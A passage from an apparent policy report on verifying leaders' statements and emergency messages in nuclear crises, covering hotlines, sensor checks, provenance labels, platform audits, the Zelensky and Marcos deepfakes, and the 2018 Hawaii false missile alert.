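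China's silence after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023 was a different failure, which Steins cites as a refusal to respond. Walker and Wehsener had reported similar complaints from American officials the year before. They quote the analyst Tong Zhao, who explains that China fears its adversaries will use crisis hotlines to spread disinformation. Proving that the caller is American wouldn't ease that fear, since it is the Americans whom China distrusts. A norm of answering at any hour addresses the problem directly, but China has argued that better crisis communication should wait until broader security conditions improve. It is unlikely to accept the norm before then, let alone follow it in a crisis.

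Authenticity and sincerity are therefore separate questions. Casler and Jost, in *Lost in Transmission* (2025), add that communication can fail even when the sender is genuine and sincere, because officials garble what their leader means. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Kremlin sent contradictory cables within days of each other, and American officials struggled to tell whether it wanted a peaceful settlement. Signatures would have proved both cables genuine without showing which one to believe.

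Casler and Jost's remedy is closer contact between leaders and officials within the sender's government. They compare India's diplomacy before and after reforms in the mid-1960s. In 1962, poor contact between leaders and officials produced confused signals, which contributed to China's decision to fight. By the 1965 war with Pakistan, closer contact had made India's messages much clearer. Two cases aren't conclusive, but they suggest that a president who wants foreigners to understand him should make sure his own foreign ministry understands him too.

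### Comparing the message with sensors and intelligence

If the video announces a launch, the officer can check for missiles without first settling whether the video is real. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) explains that American satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile in mid-flight. The Council on Foreign Relations describes intelligence agencies trying to confirm an attack with several sources within minutes. This check can run alongside the call to the other government, and it is usually more valuable than the call because it doesn't need the rival's cooperation.

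If sensors detect no attack, the president's claim is probably false for now, and the officer's leader has time to wait. The video could still be real, because the president may be bluffing or may have recorded it before giving the order. Sensors help much less with a threat to attack tomorrow. Analysts would then look for bombers dispersing, submarines leaving port or officials moving to bunkers, but these signs can take hours or days to interpret.

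The officer must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Ten foreign newspapers may report the president's announcement because they have all seen the same clip. The greatest danger is the case Dumbacher describes, in which a false alarm and a forged speech seem to confirm each other. If neither has independent support, she should tell her leader so rather than present them as two sources.

### Advising the leader

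By now the officer may know that the video is unsigned, that the other government hasn't answered and that satellites have detected no launch. She should report each result separately, with a rough probability that the clip is genuine. "We cannot authenticate this" can easily turn into "this is fake" as her report passes up the chain of command, and the missing-signature calculation shows how wrong that conclusion could be.

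Chambers and colleagues want officials to prepare for such moments through exercises for senior advisers and a handbook for nuclear crises. They also want emergency conferences to give the president brief information in language an elected politician can follow, without pushing him towards a decision. Their study covers nuclear decisions in general, but a page on suspect recordings would fit in the handbook. It could list the public keys the government holds, the numbers to call and the countries whose leaders normally sign their statements.

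The main argument for preparing channels in advance is that nobody has time for a forensic investigation during an attack. Video analysts might need days to settle a question that a stored key or a working hotline can settle in seconds or minutes. The main argument against relying on these channels is that the other government has to cooperate. David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, told the Geneva workshop that even the most resilient line fails if one party hesitates to respond. He stressed that officials need relationships with their counterparts, and authority to speak for their governments, before a crisis begins.

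Experts also disagree about how much the time pressure matters. The Congressional Research Service describes critics who want the United States to give up the option of launching before incoming missiles land, partly because it received several false warnings during the Cold War. Defenders reply that a president can always wait and would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous information for an all-out attack. Chambers and colleagues would keep the option for its deterrent value but recommend making US forces more survivable so that a president feels less need to use it. Once a missile is flying between India and Pakistan, a call to the other capital would probably come too late, so authentication could help them mainly by preventing a forgery from provoking the launch.

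Wilde returned to his case for institutional safeguards in a September 2025 podcast, *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde*. In it, Sherman, Wilde and Patja (2025) discuss fakery as an old feature of audiovisual media and how institutions, policy and law might respond with less focus on technology. Tech Policy Press published a related argument that provenance systems are only as credible as the institutions that validate them.

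The hoax calls support Wilde's argument, because careful staff could have stopped most of them with an ordinary telephone. But institutions work faster with good tools. An official who must verify every message still needs a way to do so within five minutes, and using a public key that his ministry collected last year may be the only way that doesn't depend on someone in the rival capital answering the phone.

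## Convincing a frightened public

A foreign ministry can check a president's digital signature with a key it stored in advance, but almost nobody else will. Most people will see the president's address as a clip in a social media feed or a message from a relative. The clip's credential helps them only if it survives sharing, the app displays it, and they notice and believe it.

Invented figures can illustrate how these conditions combine to limit a credential's effect. Suppose 60 per cent of credentials survive sharing and apps display half of those. Viewers notice 20 per cent of those displayed, and 70 per cent of the people who notice one believe it. The credential then convinces 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.042 of viewers, or about 4 per cent. If apps displayed every surviving credential, the figure would double to about 8 per cent. Even with 90 per cent success at every stage, about a third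 of viewers would remain unconvinced.

A newsroom can avoid most of these problems by checking the original file once and telling its audience that the address is genuine. Viewers who trust the newsroom then don't need to see a credential themselves.

### What platforms display

Websites often strip credentials from uploaded files, and recent audits suggest that platforms also display them unreliably. The audits measured whether platforms label AI-generated files, not whether they show credentials on genuine video, but the two tasks overlap because platforms rely partly on C2PA data to spot AI files.

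Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026) described an audit of more than 200 AI-generated images and videos posted on five platforms. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar test, run in September with 17 files from ten AI tools. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signs of AI, but the platforms labelled 36 of the test's 59 uploads within a day.

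| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's audit | Labelled by Rijsbosch and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

The samples are small and the two audits used different tools, so Instagram may have improved less than the table suggests. Performance also varies with the tool that made the file. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models in the March audit. In September it failed to label the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded.

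A label may also be hard to find. Among the labelled posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, 40 per cent of labels on Instagram and 18 per cent on YouTube appeared only in the post's description, which takes a tap or two to open. When Young and colleagues posted a signed AI image in February 2026, LinkedIn displayed its credentials automatically. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok showed an AI label after the person posting the image chose to add one.

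The most worrying result is that platforms often failed to label deepfakes of the kind that would circulate in a crisis. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and identified 43 deepfakes among 400 of the posts they found. Only 14 of the 43 carried a platform's AI label. A missing label is therefore very weak evidence that a president's address is real.

### Whether labels change beliefs

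Provenance labels can make people doubt honest media as well as deceptive media. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) reports an online experiment with 595 people in the United States and Britain. Provenance information often made participants doubt deceptive images and videos, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several sources. But when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest media, because they mistook a problem with the record for a problem with the media. People could likewise disbelieve a president's genuine address if a website damaged its provenance record.

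News organisations have had more encouraging results. In an experiment with 6,114 people from the audiences of six news sources in the United States, Britain and Norway, provenance labels made images seem more credible and increased trust in the news source. Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance* reports BBC research in which labels brought little benefit once people's trust in an image was above a medium level. Labels could therefore help in a crisis, when many viewers would be doubtful, but people calmly judging news previews are a poor guide to how people would react if they thought missiles were coming.

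Audio looks harder. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the fake parts of 20 recordings, and showed some of them a label saying that the audio came from a trusted source. Listeners did worse than chance on wholly synthetic speech. The label had no overall effect on accuracy, though with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

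*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people, on whether warnings stop deepfakes from influencing viewers. The first two used a video of a fictional official admitting to a bribe. In the second experiment, 32 of the 37 people who saw the deepfake without a warning judged him guilty because of it. A specific warning that the video was fake reduced this to 16 of 34. In a comparison group, whose video had noise over the confession, the figure was 5 of 48. The third experiment used a different story and a newer deepfake, and 28 of 50 people still relied on the video after a specific warning.

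Some of these people didn't believe the warning, but across the three experiments, roughly half of those who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to judge guilt. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional setting may have confused people about what counted as evidence. A participant might reasonably assume that a made-up official in a psychology experiment is supposed to be guilty. The result probably overstates how many citizens would still believe a surrender was real after their president denied it, but it is a good reason not to rely on a warning label alone.

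False warnings also reduced a video's influence. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that the real video was a deepfake, the share who judged the official guilty because of it fell from 35 of 39 to 25 of 38. An enemy could likewise claim that a leader's genuine address is fake. Even a general reminder that deepfakes exist weakened the real video's influence, and Clark and Lewandowsky advise against giving one. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which warnings made people more sceptical of both real and fake videos.

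### Zelensky and Marcos

These results are relevant to pre-bunking, which means warning people about a fake before it appears. Ukraine gave a specific warning on 2 March 2022, when a government communications centre told the public that Russia might release a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering. Two weeks later, hackers put such a video on the website of a Ukrainian television channel, and it spread on social media. Zelensky responded the same day with a video in which he dismissed the fake as a "childish provocation" and said Ukraine would not lay down its arms.

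The fake had little apparent effect, but nobody can tell how much the warning contributed to that. Clark and Lewandowsky call the episode a near miss, largely because the deepfake was so poor. Zelensky had also been posting frequent videos from Kyiv, so Ukrainians knew how he looked and sounded and where to find his reply.

The Philippines responded more slowly to a forgery that was in some ways more dangerous. In April 2024 a video combined still pictures of ships in the South China Sea with a clone of President Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s voice. The voice appeared to direct the armed forces to act against China, a nuclear-armed state. The Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States, and the two countries were about to begin a large joint exercise.

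In *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat*, a thesis at Auckland University of Technology, Zagrusvon (2025) estimates that the original appeared between the evening of 19 April and the evening of 20 April. She relied on channel statistics and news reports because YouTube had removed it.

| Event | Date | Approximate time since the clip appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Marcos's communications office denies the order on Facebook | 23 April, evening | 3 to 4 days |
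| *Manila Bulletin* and GMA report the denial | 23 April, late evening | A few hours after the denial |
| The *Inquirer* reports that the YouTube channel is inactive, but that another account has reposted the clip | 25 April | 5 to 6 days |
| The communications office says the video is no longer online | 26 April | 6 to 7 days |
| State media describe removals involving Google, Meta, TikTok and X | 30 April | 10 to 11 days |

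The thesis gives some of these intervals to the minute, but its time-zone conversions don't always agree, so only the rough order of events is reliable. Its dates for the platforms' actions are the dates they were reported, and YouTube may have acted earlier. Even so, the government left the recording unanswered for about three days, far longer than any decision window in a missile crisis. Most of the early news coverage Zagrusvon found repeated the denial rather than independently exposing the forgery. She found no sign that any platform had put a warning label on the clip.

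Signing Marcos's real statements would not by itself have shortened this delay. Someone in his office would still have had to notice the recording, establish that he had given no such order and get permission to say so. Ukraine had done much of that work beforehand because it expected the forgery.

### Emergency alerts

A government that needs to reach everyone at once can send an emergency alert to their phones. In the United States, an official writes the alert in approved software and signs it with a digital certificate. A federal system called IPAWS checks the signature and confirms that the official's agency may send that kind of alert to that area. It then passes the message to mobile networks, which broadcast it to every compatible phone in range.

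The authentication stops before the alert reaches the public. The phone receives no government signature to check, and accepts the message because it arrived in the right format from what appears to be a mobile mast. In *This Is Your President Speaking* (2019), Gyuhong Lee and colleagues showed how to exploit this with cheap radio equipment that imitates a 4G mast. They calculated that four low-power transmitters could send a false presidential alert to almost everyone in a 50,000-seat stadium, with a 90 per cent success rate. Fooling a whole country this way would take an enormous number of transmitters, but a false alert in one crowded place could still do a lot of harm.

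Lee and colleagues proposed adding digital signatures to alerts so that phones could verify them. Phone makers and networks would have to agree on whose keys to trust, and a visitor's phone would need the keys of the country it was in. The signatures would not authenticate a screenshot of an alert, and a fake is easier to spread as a screenshot.

### The Hawaii missile alert

A signature would have made no difference to the best-known false alert. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way, that people should seek shelter immediately, and that this was not a drill.

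The alert came from the state's own emergency agency. A supervisor had started an unannounced exercise by playing staff a recorded message that included the word "exercise" but also the phrase "this is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert said he had thought the attack was real. As with the hijacked Putin broadcast, a false message went out on a genuine channel, but this time the sender was authorised to use it.

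The agency soon knew there was no missile, but it had no correction ready to send to phones. It posted a denial on social media at about 8:20. Governor David Ige learned of the mistake within minutes but didn't tweet until 8:24, later explaining that he hadn't known his Twitter password. A missile from North Korea would have taken about 20 minutes to arrive, but the correction didn't reach phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

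During those 38 minutes many people called their families, gathered in bathrooms or tried to find out whether the warning was true. Some parents lowered children into storm drains, and some people drove dangerously fast to reach relatives. Others carried on with their morning. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later sorted tweets from the period and found that attempts to authenticate the alert were one of the main themes. After the correction, people wrote more about distrusting the authorities and not knowing what they should have done.

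Hawaii then required two people to approve an alert and prepared a cancellation message. These inexpensive reforms address the actual failure better than a stronger digital signature would.

### Whether people panic

Disaster researchers have found that mass panic is rare, though officials often worry that frightening news will cause it. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who studied disasters from the 1950s onwards, used the word "panic" only for headlong flight in which people abandon their ordinary concern for others. He found that it usually occurred only when people thought they were about to be trapped and felt powerless and alone. Far more often, people in disasters look for relatives and help strangers, as most did when evacuating the World Trade Center in 2001 and during Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018.

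Even calm people can cause problems if many of them leave an area at once. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Pennsylvania's governor advised the few thousand pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people left the wider area, many of them as a precaution after hearing conflicting statements from officials and the company. A similar movement during a nuclear crisis could block roads that armed forces need, and a rival might mistake it for a planned evacuation before an attack.

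Research on warnings also finds that people seldom act on one message. They usually ask friends, check other channels or look outside first. This protects them against forgeries but delays their response when the warning is real. A government can make checking quicker by putting the same statement on television, radio, phones and its website at the same time. None of this research covers a population under actual nuclear attack, so it is better evidence for telling people the truth quickly than for predicting what they will do next.

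### Trust in the signer

People who authenticate a statement may still distrust the government that issued it. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, altered to show her in tears. The homeland security secretary's account had already posted the original, the Associated Press reported in *The White House vowes ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani 2026). According to Poynter, the alteration also darkened her skin, and millions of people had seen the picture on X by the time news outlets debunked it.

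A White House official answered the criticism by writing that the "memes will continue". A valid signature would have proved that the picture came from the White House, and an accurate manifest would have recorded the editing, but neither would have repaired the damage to the White House's credibility. The next time the White House posts an urgent video, some viewers will remember that it published a realistic fake and defended it as a joke.

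Such distrust increases the liar's dividend, the advantage gained by dismissing genuine evidence as fake because fakes are known to be common. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), describes a case from the Iran war. On 28 February 2026 US strikes hit a primary school in Minab, and Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was real.

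Iran's government had spent decades dismissing evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, so it was poorly placed to ask the public to believe it. Alimardani and Rigot argue that this history also endangered civilians. During the attacks of June 2025, some Iranians assumed their government was inventing the death toll. They also distrusted Israel's evacuation warnings, which were often vague and sometimes arrived at night during an internet blackout. Fake emergency alerts then circulated alongside the official ones. Digital signatures could have helped anyone able to check them tell the real warnings from the fakes, but they could not have persuaded Iranians to trust Israel or their own government.

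Signing has a mixed effect on the liar's dividend. A president who signs a threat can't easily claim later that it was a deepfake unless he also says someone stole his key. But if he signs all his official statements and a genuine private recording leaks, he can cite its missing signature as evidence that it's fake.

### Building a reputation before a crisis

Long before AI, people coped with unreliable evidence by asking who vouched for it. *What happens when seeing is no longer believing?* (Shapiro and McIntyre, 2025) argues that old approaches based on reputation, with help from modern technology, offer a way forward. Provenance makes it harder for a forger to use a trusted name. It also lets people hold the owner of that name responsible for what he signs, which gives him a reason to be careful. The news experiments partly support this, since labels raised trust in the publisher as well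 as the picture.

The main objection, published in Tech Policy Press, is that verification achieves little if people ignore the markers or no longer care whether something is authentic. A government would also need to build its reputation before a crisis. It would have to sign its routine announcements for months or years, so that people expect a signature and find its absence odd. Trials such as those by the British government and Ukraine's public broadcaster are a start. The government would also need to correct its own errors publicly and keep doctored pictures off the accounts it uses for emergencies.

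Broadcasters also have work to do, because many people turn to television in a crisis. Kodera explains that a credential should last from the camera lens to the viewer's screen, but much of newsrooms' specialist editing software doesn't support credentials. He says the remaining tasks include signing footage when it is shot, using the organisation's own identity and measuring how many credentials survive each step.

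Some citizens will never believe their government, however carefully it behaves. The best way to reach them is probably through someone they trust, such as an opposition leader, a local doctor or a foreign broadcaster. If those people already have the government's public key and know how to use it, they can check a televised address themselves and confirm that it came from the government without endorsing what the president said.
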